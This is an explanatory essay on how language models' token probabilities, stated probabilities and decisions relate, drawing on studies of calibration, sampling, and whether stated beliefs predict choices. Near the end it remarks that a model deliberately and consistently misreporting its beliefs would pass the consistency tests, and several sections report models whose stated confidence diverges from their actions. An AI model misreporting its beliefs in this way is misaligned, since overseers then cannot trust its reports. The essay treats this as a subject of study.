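Even an explicit instruction to produce random outcomes doesn't make token probabilities match the chances. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and repeated the request 200 times at temperature 1. It answered A every time. The paper scores such results by their total variation distance from the target:

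$$TV(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of answers that were $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the target probability of $x$. The distance is 0 if the two distributions match exactly and 1 if they have no outcome in common. For GPT-4o, which answered A every time, the distance is ½(|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) = 0.3.

Across five target distributions, including a fair coin and a uniform choice from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's average distance from the target was 0.52. A model that always gave the most probable answer would score 0.54, so GPT-4o sampled hardly better than a model with no randomness. But when the researchers asked it to write down the probabilities, or to list 20 outcomes in a single reply, the average distance was 0.03.

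The collapse is visible in the log-probabilities before any token is sampled. For the 0.7 and 0.3 target, the log-probability of A exceeded that of B by 14.75, so at temperature 1 the model would answer B about once in 2.5 million runs. Sampling at temperature $T$ divides this gap by $T$, so matching the target odds requires $e^{14.75/T} = 0.7/0.3$, or a temperature of about 17. OpenAI allows at most 2. Without the instruction about probabilities, the gap was only 6.5. The instruction made the model favor A more strongly, as though it were a hint about which answer to give. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, GPT-4o answered B every time.

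Reasoning didn't help either. In one version, the researchers told GPT-4o to draw a number between 0 and 1, answer A if it fell below 0.7, and answer B otherwise. That method works if the number is random, but GPT-4o's numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A in every run even though it followed the procedure correctly.

The same pattern held in five other models. The table shows each model's average distance across the five targets when it sampled, and its largest distance on any one target when it listed 20 outcomes.

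| Model | Sampling, average distance | Describing, largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.050 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.015 |

These near-perfect descriptions are less impressive than they look, because the prompt contained the target, such as "0.7 and 0.3", and the model could repeat it. The lists of 20 outcomes weren't independent draws, since GPT-4o wrote them in almost the same order each time, alternating heads and tails for the fair coin. When the researchers asked for a list of one, the failure was as severe as before.

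#### Survey answers

A test in which the model has to supply the distribution itself is more informative. The same paper used 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with a five-point scale. In one method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, described by attributes such as age, education and party, and the researchers pooled the answers. In the other, it estimated the share of the public that would choose each option. The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. The estimates had an average distance of 0.22, which is less than half as large but still not small.

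A model could hold the same beliefs in both cases and still produce these results. Suppose 60% of every group in the population agrees with a statement. A model that knows this and always gives each simulated person's likelier answer will produce 100% agreement, a distance of 0.4 from the true distribution. If asked for the distribution instead, it will answer 60% and 40%, a distance of 0. GPT-4o's answers fit this account, since it gave the same answer in all 50 repeats for 57 of 100 combinations of person and question. Wagner and Abend expect this best-guess behaviour from post-trained models.

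There is some evidence that the two methods draw on a common source. When the researchers varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description of the person, Qwen3-8B's pooled answers moved closer to the distribution the model described, and the distance fell from 0.507 to 0.291. Added randomness alone would have pulled the answers towards a uniform distribution, but they ended up closer to the model's description than to uniform, which was 0.360 away.

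### Stating a prior and using one

A language model can also state a prior for a statistical problem, or make predictions from which researchers infer one. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) tried both in *AutoElicit* to build medical prediction models from very few labelled cases. The prediction models were linear, meaning that each prediction is a weighted sum of a patient's features. One task was to predict urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes.

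To obtain a stated prior, the researchers asked a language model to act as an expert and give a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. They repeated this with 100 rewordings of the task and combined the 100 resulting bell curves. To obtain the prior behind the predictions, they told GPT-3.5-turbo to predict as a linear model would, without showing it any example cases. They gave it 25 made-up patients at a time and calculated the weights that best reproduced its predictions. For example, if its predicted log-odds of infection rose by 0.1 for each additional unit of a feature, that feature's weight was 0.1, even if the model stated a different weight when asked.

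The stated priors differed from the priors implied by the predictions on all five medical tasks. Capstick and colleagues compared them with an energy statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. It ranged from 0.15 for diagnosing an underactive thyroid to 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The weights implied by the predictions often centred near zero, which would give the features little influence. The stated priors generally contained more useful information. On the infection task, a model that started from a stated prior reached a given accuracy more than six months earlier in the study than one that started from an uninformative prior.

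Capstick and colleagues consider two explanations. The stated prior may misrepresent what the language model knows, or the model may be unable to use its knowledge when it predicts. They favour the second, and the usefulness of the stated priors supports this view. Hu and Levy found that asking questions generally revealed less about what a model knows than its probabilities did, whereas in Capstick and colleagues' work asking revealed more.

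The comparison covers only one old model, though. The fitted weights also reflect more than a prior, because predicting for a made-up patient means multiplying and adding several numbers. GPT-3.5-turbo did this unreliably, and poor arithmetic could push the weights towards zero. After the researchers added real cases to the prompt, the predictions for two of the tasks were no longer close to linear, so the fitted weights for those tasks mean little.

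### Which number is better calibrated

When there is no known distribution to compare with, researchers can test whether token probabilities or stated probabilities better match how often the model is right. Published results conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled answers and another in which token probabilities were better for less common questions. It suggests that the result depends on what text comes before the answer when researchers measure its probability.

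The experiment tested five open chat models on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations. Each model gave its best guess and a probability that the guess was correct. The researchers then kept the guess and the stated probability fixed, and measured the token probability of the guess after different prompts. They used the geometric mean of the guess's token probabilities, which doesn't penalise long answers. For example, if the two words of "Charles Darwin" had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, the geometric mean would be $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.95} = 0.92$.

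The guesses had an average token probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The table gives the calibration error and the AUROC, which is the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

| Measure of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
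| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The stated probability had a higher AUROC than the token probability in one context and a lower one in the other. The token probabilities had almost the same average calibration error in both contexts, but the errors went in opposite directions. Token probabilities were usually too low after the bare question, where they averaged 0.15, and too high in all 20 combinations after the original prompt, where they averaged 0.73. The lower average is closer to the accuracy of a model that answers 30% of questions correctly, and the higher one is closer to that of a model that answers 65% correctly. When the context changed, the gap between the stated and token scores within a combination moved by 0.287 on average, and which of the two was better calibrated changed in 8 of the 20.

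Most of the shift came from the instruction. When the researchers asked only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, the stated probability lost its advantage in AUROC and the token probability scored slightly higher. A likely reason is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a two-word answer has a low probability even if the model is confident in the fact. Asking for a short guess reduces this competition between wordings. The effect was weaker in base models and also appeared in chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

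Stated probabilities also have defects. When the researchers supplied an answer and asked only for the probability that it was right, the models barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. The stated probability also depended on how the researchers wrote a correct answer, and it was biased towards a model's own mistakes.

### One belief or two questions

On one interpretation, the network has a single credence, and each method measures it with different distortions. Post-training exaggerates the token probability, and the model's tendency to write round numbers makes the stated one less precise. Hu and Levy's distinction between competence and performance is a version of this view in which token probabilities are the more accurate measure. If the interpretation is right, the two numbers should converge as researchers remove the distortions. The clearest support is the survey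 experiment with varied prompts, in which the sampled answers moved towards the described distribution.

On the other interpretation, the two methods measure different things. The next-token distribution is the network's estimate of how this text continues, or, after post-training, of which answer to give. The stated probability is an answer to a question about the world. A person can consistently bet on the favourite in every race while putting its chance at 70%, and a model can likewise always answer A while describing the odds as 70 to 30. This explains why post-training could ruin the sampling of Llama 3.1 8B while leaving its descriptions about as good as the base model's or better.

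The second interpretation can excuse too much, because it can explain any disagreement between the two numbers by treating them as answers to different questions. It doesn't excuse the answer "anxiety" in Sam's case, because the question had one right answer and the model's own arithmetic pointed to burnout. It also doesn't fully excuse the model's dice rolls. Predicting human habits may be good forecasting, but a user who says a die is fair and asks for a simulated roll wants fair rolls.

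One way to test the two views is to give a model new evidence and check whether both numbers change. If both reflect one credence, evidence that changes it should change them both, even if neither shows the exact size of the change. The dice scenarios with partial information come close to this test. The models usually took the hint into account in the multiple-choice form but often failed to in the completion, which is hard to explain if both answers draw on one updated credence. But a model may be able to choose the right fraction from a list by doing a familiar calculation or, as in Sam's case, by eliminating the wrong options, so a correct choice doesn't prove that it updated its credence. A stronger test would ask for the number without listing options and measure the completion probabilities at the same point in the text.

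The calibration results are also a problem for the single-credence view. If both numbers measured one credence, some rule should convert one into the other. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, the stated probabilities stayed fixed while the average token probability of the same guesses went from 0.149 in one context to 0.732 in another, so no single rule can fit both. Each prompt could still have its own rule, but a researcher would have to estimate it from the stated probabilities, and could then no longer use the token probabilities as an independent check on them.

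## Which number explains a model's choices

When a model's token probability and stated probability differ, one can ask which better predicts what the model does. Someone who lets a model recommend treatments needs to know how a stated probability, such as 30%, relates to its recommendation. Decision theorists have long worked in the other direction, inferring a person's credences from their choices.

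### Credences from choices

In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a degree of belief by the gambles a person would accept. Suppose a person values three prizes at $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. They don't mind whether they get $\alpha$ for certain or a gamble that gives $\beta$ if it rains and $\gamma$ if it stays dry. Their credence in rain is then

$$Cr(\text{rain}) = \frac{\alpha - \gamma}{\beta - \gamma}$$

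With prizes worth 3.5, 10 and 0, the credence is 0.35. Ramsey also showed how to get the three values from the person's choices, so the method doesn't assume that money is worth the same to everyone. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among actions meet certain conditions, those preferences determine exactly one set of credences, along with a utility for each outcome. One condition is that a person who would rather bet on rain than on wind for a small prize would also rather bet on rain for a large prize.

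A medical decision shows the method at work. Suppose a missed illness costs 4 and a needless treatment costs 1. If the patient is ill with probability $p$, treating has an expected cost of $1 - p$ and not treating has an expected cost of $4p$. Treating is better when $4p > 1 - p$, which means when $p$ exceeds 0.2. In general, the threshold is

$$p^{*} = \frac{c_{\text{needless}}}{c_{\text{needless}} + c_{\text{missed}}}$$

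A single decision to treat shows only that the agent's credence is above 0.2, but changing the costs narrows the range. If the agent stops treating the patient when a missed illness costs 2, which raises the threshold to 1/3, its credence is between 0.2 and 1/3.

This works only if the agent accepts the penalties it is given. If nobody knows what the agent cares about, its decision to treat is consistent with a credence of 0.3 and penalties of 4 and 1, but also with a credence of 0.05 and a penalty of 50 for a missed illness. Psychologists often assume that people prefer more money and pay them for accurate reports. Researchers can't easily assume this about a language model or offer it a payment it has reason to want.

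### Testing a stated probability without knowing the utilities

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared stated probabilities with choices without assuming any particular utilities. They described a patient to a model and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

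They don't require the model to choose the best action every time. Instead, they compare it with a perturbed utility maximiser, an agent that chooses a probability for each action:

$$q = \arg\max_{\lambda} \left[ \sum_a \lambda_a\, EU_a - C(\lambda) \right]$$

Here $\lambda$ is a possible set of probabilities for the actions, $EU_a$ is the expected utility of action $a$ given the agent's credence, and $C$ is a strictly convex penalty. One choice of penalty, the negative entropy, gives the softmax formula that also turns logits into token probabilities. With a credence of 0.3 and the costs above, treating has an expected cost of 0.7 and not treating one of 1.2, so the agent treats with probability

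$$\frac{e^{-0.7}}{e^{-0.7} + e^{-1.2}} = 0.62$$

At a credence of 0.6, the agent treats with probability 0.88. Another penalty keeps the agent close to a default policy, and many developers use a penalty like this when they post-train models.

The utilities can take any values, but they may depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If they could also depend on the patient's description, one could explain any behaviour by saying that the agent likes treating patients of that description.

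#### Information in the actions

A perturbed utility maximiser uses the patient's description only to form its credence. Among patients for whom it has the same credence, its choice is random, so the patients it treats should be ill no more often than the others. If the stated probability $p$ is the model's credence, the action $A$ should therefore be independent of the patient's true state $\theta$ once one knows $p$:

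$$A \perp \theta \mid p$$

Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of illness and treats half of them. Of the treated patients, 45% turn out to be ill, compared with 15% of the untreated ones. Overall, 30% are ill, so the stated probability is perfectly calibrated. But the patients the model chose to treat were more likely to be ill, so its decisions used information about the illness that the stated 30% leaves out.

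One can measure the violation by how much knowing the actions improves a forecast. Predicting 0.30 for every patient gives a mean squared error of 0.21. Predicting 0.45 for treated patients and 0.15 for untreated ones gives 0.1875, which is 11% lower. Recalibration can't remove the violation, because any correction to the 30% applies equally to both groups.

#### Actions that follow the number

A model that wrote random numbers and took random actions would pass the independence test, so Yamin and colleagues add a requirement called cyclic monotonicity. It takes a simple form when there are only two states, ill and healthy. For each action, let $d_a$ be its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. For any two stated probabilities $p < p'$, the agent must satisfy

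$$\sum_a q_a(p)\, d_a \leq \sum_a q_a(p')\, d_a$$

With the costs above, $d$ is 1 for treating and −4 for not treating, so the condition requires that treatment not become rarer as the stated probability rises. A third action makes the condition more flexible. Suppose deferring to a doctor costs the same whether or not the patient is ill, so its $d$ is 0.

| Stated probability | Treat | Defer | Don't treat | Weighted sum of $d$ |
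|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 70% | −2.60 |
| 60% | 15% | 80% | 5% | −0.05 |

The model treats fewer patients at 60% than at 30%, but it still passes, because it has mostly switched from not treating to deferring.

Since nobody knows a model's utilities, the test searches for any values of $d$ that fit. Yamin and colleagues sort the stated probabilities into five groups, scale $d$ to run from 0 to 1, and choose the values that make the smallest rise between neighbouring groups as large as possible. They call this smallest rise $\hat{\gamma}$. A model that treats 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% of the patients in the five groups has a $\hat{\gamma}$ of 0.1. The maximum is 0.25 if all five groups differ, and a negative value means that no utilities fit. A model that treated fewer patients the more likely they were to be ill would also pass, because some strange utilities would justify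 that policy.

They prove that these two conditions are all we can test without further assumptions. If a model's answers meet both, they could have come from an agent whose credences are the stated probabilities. That agent is of nearly the same kind, but its penalty need only meet a slightly weaker condition.

### The size of the violations

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests in four clinical settings, with 200 cases in each and five repetitions. Two settings used real records, one on structural heart disease and one on diabetes. The other two used a paediatric expert's probability models of fever and of crying in infants. The table shows how much a forecast of the patient's condition based on the language model's stated probability improved when the model's action was added. The figure for Llama on diabetes is calculated from the averages they report.

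| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | about 30% | 15.2% |

A more sensitive statistical test rejected independence in all sixteen combinations of model and setting. Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. That is fair for the averages but less so for heart disease, where even GPT-5 with high reasoning did about as badly as the 30% example above.

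The models did better on monotonicity. Nine of the sixteen combinations had a $\hat{\gamma}$ clearly above zero, six were consistent with zero or a positive value, and only Llama on fever was clearly negative, at −0.011. Diabetes had the weakest results, with an average of 0.010. The models' decisions therefore usually moved with their stated probabilities, although those probabilities didn't reflect everything behind the decisions. Models that did well on these tests didn't necessarily obey the law of total probability, and no model was consistently best at obeying it.

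Random variation in the stated numbers could explain some of the violations. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the stated probability had a standard deviation of about 0.10 on average. Suppose a model usually gives one patient a 40% chance of being ill and another 20%, but happens to write 30% for both. If its decisions follow its usual estimates, it will treat the first patient more often, and patients like the first are ill more often. The model then fails the independence test even though its numbers and decisions come from the same credence.

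### One belief behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) allows for this kind of noise by treating the belief as a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which each answer reflects imperfectly. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease and should be screened. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, where players try to identify opponents with hidden roles, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it forecast which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

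For each case, they asked the model sixteen questions in separate conversations. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating of the likelihood on a five-option scale, and thirteen asked for a decision. Twelve of the decision questions came in four sets of three equivalent versions. In one set, for example, they told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, told it that a missed case was four times as bad as a needless screening, or offered it a bet that would gain 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. In all three versions, an agent who maximises expected value would screen the patient or take the bet when the probability of disease was above 20%.

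The statistical model assumes a simple relationship between the belief and each decision $j$:

$$\text{logit}\, P(a_j = 1) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\, \text{logit}(z)$$

Here $\text{logit}(z)$ is the log-odds of $z$, and $\beta_j$ is positive, so a higher belief always makes the action more likely. The average stated probability must equal $z$, which sets the scale of $z$. Smolin and Wilder fitted the relationships on some cases, then tested them on others by inferring $z$ from one group of answers and predicting the rest.

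For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where chance is 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

The belief inferred from many answers predicted behaviour best, but for strong models the stated probability alone was almost as good. For the best models, it achieved over 90% of the inferred belief's performance above chance. For example, if the inferred belief ranked 90% of pairs correctly, the stated probability would rank at least 86% correctly. The inferred belief also had an advantage in this comparison, because it drew on answers to near-copies of the decision it had to predict. For weak models, the stated probability predicted behaviour considerably worse than the inferred belief did.

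#### Where the models drew the line

Predicting which cases a model will act on is easier than predicting the probability at which it starts to act. Smolin and Wilder calculated the value of $z$ at which each model was as likely to act as not, and compared it with the threshold in the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they show, came closest to the instructed values. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the decision was described as a bet than when it was described in terms of thresholds or costs.

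If a model gives an event a 60% chance but declines a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, it turns down an expected gain of 0.8 points. Smolin and Wilder think such a model can still have a degree of belief if its answers rise and fall together, but that it doesn't convert the belief into numbers the same way for every question. They add that risk aversion could also explain the reluctance to bet.

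The models were prompted to reason before answering, so a model could estimate a probability in its reasoning, compare it with the threshold and act on the result. The stated probability would then predict the decision because the model had also used a stated probability to decide.

Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several chains of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several probabilities after each chain. Roughly half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between chains. An observer could usually still predict decisions after one chain from answers after another, but answers after the same chain were better predictors. A model's belief about a case therefore comes partly from its weights and partly from the conversation.

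### Betting against a stated belief

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared the confidence models expressed in question-and-answer tests with the models' behaviour in interactive settings, including whether they bet in line with their beliefs. Even models with well-calibrated confidence could act inconsistently.

The direction of a bet, buying or selling, is a good test because it requires few assumptions about utility. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance, and a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens costs 0.60. A cautious agent might decline to buy the ticket, but no agent who prefers more money and dislikes risk would sell it for 0.60, because selling means taking on a risk with an expected loss of 0.10.

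*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) tested models in Regent Chess, a game with hidden information, and found that a model's stated belief can disagree with its chosen move at the moment it moves. It also cites work in which models contradicted their stated confidence when betting in prediction markets, calling tools and responding to users who challenged them. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a standard, similar to monotonicity, for how models respond to challenges. A model may be generally stubborn or compliant, but on average it shouldn't give way more often on answers it is confident in than on answers it doubts.

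Asking a model for betting odds in words is a weaker test, since the model makes no choice. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked older models for fair odds on their answers to questions about causes. GPT-4o gave 1:1 odds, a probability of 50%, for 55% of its answers, and for 81% with a shorter prompt. Yet it gave 40% of its answers a confidence score of at least 95 out of 100. It probably misunderstood odds, so the odds it gave are weak evidence of its beliefs.

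#### Answering or abstaining

Deciding whether to answer a question is also a bet if wrong answers carry a penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and abstaining earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering when the penalties were high. Their stated confidence was often informative, and they would have lost far less by following a simple rule based on it.

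*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* seems to point the other way. It tested four models that don't reason in writing. Each model answered a question, rated its confidence, and then chose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The ratings were more closely related to this choice than to whether the answer was right. The two results are compatible if confidence determines which answers a model would withhold first but the penalty barely changes how many it withholds. Such a model would pass the monotonicity test and still lose many points.

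A model can also choose badly because its belief is wrong. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, every model tested was overconfident about whether it would succeed at a task, and several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. A model that accepts too many risky jobs may be choosing correctly given an inflated estimate of its chance of success.

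### When the experimenter sets the costs

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two kinds of error by stating the costs in the prompt and using problems with known probabilities. They measure regret, the extra expected cost of the model's action compared with the best one, and split it into two parts:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{belief}} + R_{\text{opt}}$$

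$R_{\text{belief}}$ is the regret the model would have if it acted perfectly on its stated probability. $R_{\text{opt}}$ is the remaining regret, which comes from the model acting differently from what that probability implies.

In the treatment example, if the true probability of illness is 0.3, the expected cost is 0.7 for treating and 1.2 for not treating, so the regret for not treating is 0.5.

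| Stated probability | Action | $R_{\text{belief}}$ | $R_{\text{opt}}$ | $R_{\text{total}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Don't treat | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | Don't treat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | Treat | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the model acts better than its stated probability implies. It might have based the decision on a more accurate belief than the one it reported, or it might have been lucky.

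Sun and colleagues gave models a list of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked about a new case. They asked separately for the probability of the outcome and for decisions at nine thresholds. On problems with one feature or none, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors in either its probabilities or its decisions, and neither did Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. On harder problems, these models' regret came mainly from wrong beliefs. But the models may have inferred a different rule from the same data, so some of those beliefs may have been wrong only by the benchmark's standard.

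Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often failed to act on its stated probabilities, even in the simplest problems. To find out why, the researchers gave it the correct probability and asked only for the action. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose the action that the probability implied. Without reasoning, it did so in only 87% to 90% of cases.

They also used reinforcement learning to improve each step separately. Rewarding accurate probabilities made the stated probabilities more accurate but didn't necessarily improve the decisions. When they rewarded good decisions instead, the decisions improved but the stated probabilities didn't become more accurate, perhaps because the models learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. Training a model only on its decisions could therefore make its stated probabilities explain less of what it does.

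### Inferring what a model values

If the costs are unknown, one can accept the stated probabilities and work out which costs would justify the model's choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for the same models on similar diagnostic tasks in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They used the softmax choice rule to fit costs for missing an illness, making a needless diagnosis and deferring. Only the ratios between these costs are meaningful, since doubling every cost and the amount of randomness leaves the choices unchanged.

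The fitted costs explained the models' decisions fairly well, but they didn't match the costs the models reported when asked. Instructing the models to apply particular costs also didn't reliably change their decisions to match. So a model's description of its values can be as unreliable a guide to its choices as its stated probability.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, made a similar comparison for the reasons models give for their choices. They gave models pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and asked which was better and which attribute mattered most. They then fitted a weight for each attribute from the model's choices. For example, if a drug is one level better on efficacy, with a weight of 1.2, and one level worse on safety, with a weight of 0.8, the fitted weights give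 a 60% probability of choosing that drug and identify efficacy as the main reason.

The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new pairs, but the attribute that the model named matched the main reason in the fitted weights only 61.0% of the time. Freedman and Toni call the underlying pattern a "superficial belief", following philosophers who hold that beliefs are stable patterns of outward behaviour. The 61% probably understates how well the models reported their reasons. When the fitted weights predicted the wrong option, their main reason was an attribute favouring the option that the model had rejected. A sensible model wouldn't name that attribute, so one could expect a match rate of at most about 80%.

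### Training models to act on their numbers

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tried to make small models act on their stated probabilities in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026). They used six Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and 200 cases from 20 datasets. One case describes a student who has failed all of their first-year courses and asks whether to offer academic support. Needless support costs 100, and failing to support a student who drops out costs 1,000, so a model should offer support if it puts the probability of dropping out above 100/1,100 = 0.091. The prompt gives the costs but not this threshold.

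They first asked each model for the probability without mentioning any decision, and averaged five answers. They then presented the case as a decision and asked for a probability and an action together. Before training, the models' probabilities shifted when the costs appeared, although the evidence hadn't changed, and their actions often contradicted the probabilities they gave in the same reply.

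Random variation has to be subtracted from such shifts. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, a model whose belief doesn't change will still seem to shift by about 0.087 on average.

The training examples paired each model's own average probability with the action that follows from it. They didn't include the true outcomes, so the training taught consistency, not accuracy. It made the models much more coherent, and much of the improvement carried over to new subjects and new descriptions of the decision. In a further experiment, the models learned to decline to decide when a prompt left out one of the costs.

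After such training, a model's stated probability explains its actions better because the developers built the connection. That makes it more useful to anyone supervising the model, but the improvement isn't evidence that the stated probability was the credence behind the model's choices before the training.

### Token probabilities in the same tests

These experiments provide much less evidence about token probabilities. None of Smolin and Wilder's sixteen answers is a token probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* applies its tests only to stated probabilities, though they would work for any measure of belief. The studies of decisions under given costs also asked models to state a number. A direct comparison would run the same tests on the same decisions, using the normalised probability of "Yes" after "Is this patient ill?" in place of the stated 30%.

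When a model is asked for a decision, the probability of the word "treat" corresponds to $q$ in the choice rule, the probability of taking an action, so it depends on the costs as well as the credence. In the softmax example, a credence of 0.3 gives "treat" a probability of 0.62, so reading the 0.62 as a credence in illness would roughly double the real figure. Recovering the 0.3 from the 0.62 requires knowing both the costs and how random the agent's choices are.

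Even a direct comparison might not favour either measure, because the two tests are insensitive to scale. With two possible states, both depend only on which patients receive the same number and on how the numbers rank them. Suppose post-training exaggerates a model's token probabilities, turning 0.6 into 0.9 and 0.7 into 0.97, without changing their order. If the original probabilities pass both tests, so do the exaggerated ones. Finding the right scale requires decisions where the loss from each kind of error is known, so that it matters whether the model starts to treat at 0.2 or 0.4. The strongest evidence that stated probabilities have the right scale is therefore that GPT-5.6 Terra's decision thresholds came close to the instructed ones, although the model could have reached them by calculating in its written reasoning.

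### What a failed test can show

Because the tests allow for any utilities that depend on the action and the patient's state, unusual values of that kind can't explain a failure. Risk aversion can't explain one either, because Yamin and colleagues prove that the independence condition still holds for agents who weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities, as people do in prospect theory, psychology's standard account of risky choice. A failure means that the number the model wrote doesn't fully describe the belief it acted on.

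The model may still have such a belief. For capable models, the number Smolin and Wilder inferred left little unexplained. They tested the condition that decisions carry no further information about the truth once that number is known, and the average violation was below 5% of the frequency of the event. But they calculated the number partly from the decisions they were testing, which makes the condition easier to meet.

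Failing the test also doesn't show whether a model has a hidden belief or a hidden preference about certain patients. Suppose a model gives a 75-year-old and a 35-year-old the same 30% chance of illness but treats only the older patient, because it considers a missed illness worse in old age. If older patients are ill more often, its actions will predict illness better than its stated probabilities do, and it will fail the test even though it reported its beliefs honestly. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that no observation of this kind could separate the two explanations, and they choose to count any extra information about illness in the model's actions as part of its belief.

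Not knowing a model's utilities also limits what we can learn when it passes the tests. Suppose a model treats patients when its credence exceeds 0.2 but always states double its credence. Its stated probabilities would pass both tests, and an observer who trusted them would infer a threshold of 0.4 and conclude that the model considers a missed illness 1.5 times as bad as a needless treatment, when it acts as if a missed illness were four times as bad. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs in this consistent way would also pass.

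## Which number, if either, deserves to be called the model's prior

Expected utility theory ranks an agent's options with a formula that takes credences as one of its two inputs:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s Cr(s)\, u(a, s)$$

Each $s$ is a way the world might be, such as rain or no rain, and $u(a,s)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in that state. Treating a language model as the agent requires a source for $Cr$. The obvious sources are the next-token distribution and the stated probability, but researchers can also infer a credence from the model's choices or look for one in its activations.

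### Four demands on a prior

A prior has to assign credences to propositions. The states in the formula are states of the world, so a probability for the word "Yes" does not belong in it.

A prior also has to be coherent, because otherwise the best action can depend on how one divides up the states. Suppose an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 0.5, and an agent has a credence of 0.4 in rain, 0.3 in light rain and 0.3 in heavy rain. If the agent treats rain as one state, it should leave the umbrella at home. If it treats light and heavy rain as separate states, their credences add up to 0.6, so it should take the umbrella.

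An agent has to update its credences by conditionalizing on new evidence. If its later credences bear no relation to its earlier ones, none of them works as a prior. Its actions also have to follow from its credences, or the credences don't explain its behavior.

A number doesn't have to be accurate to count as a prior. Someone who is 99% sure of a drought in a rainforest has a prior, though a poor one.

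None of the four candidates clearly meets all four demands.

| Candidate | Covers propositions | Coherent | Updates | Guides action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token distribution | No, only strings | Exactly, over strings | Exactly, on strings | Produces every output |
| Stated probability | Yes, any that one can ask about | Nearly, in the strongest models | Usually in the right direction | Yes, in the strongest models |
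| Credence inferred from choices | Only those the choices turn on | Built in for a single yes-or-no question | Little evidence | Yes, by construction |
| Internal representation of truth | Patchily | Early attempts failed on negation | Little evidence | Some evidence |

A prior also needs a starting point. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model's memory is easy to reset, because every new conversation starts from the same state. A person's memory can't be reset this way. "The model's prior" can therefore mean its credences at the start of a conversation, before the user has given it any evidence, although its weights already reflect everything in its training text.

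### What would count as a credence

On the mentalist view, a credence is a state inside the agent that helps cause its behavior. Keeling and Street explain that if a model has credences in this sense, physically different systems must be able to share a mental state. The simplest way to allow this is to hold that a credence is whatever plays a certain role in a system's computations, whether the system is made of neurons or silicon. One can accept this about credences and still deny that models feel anything.

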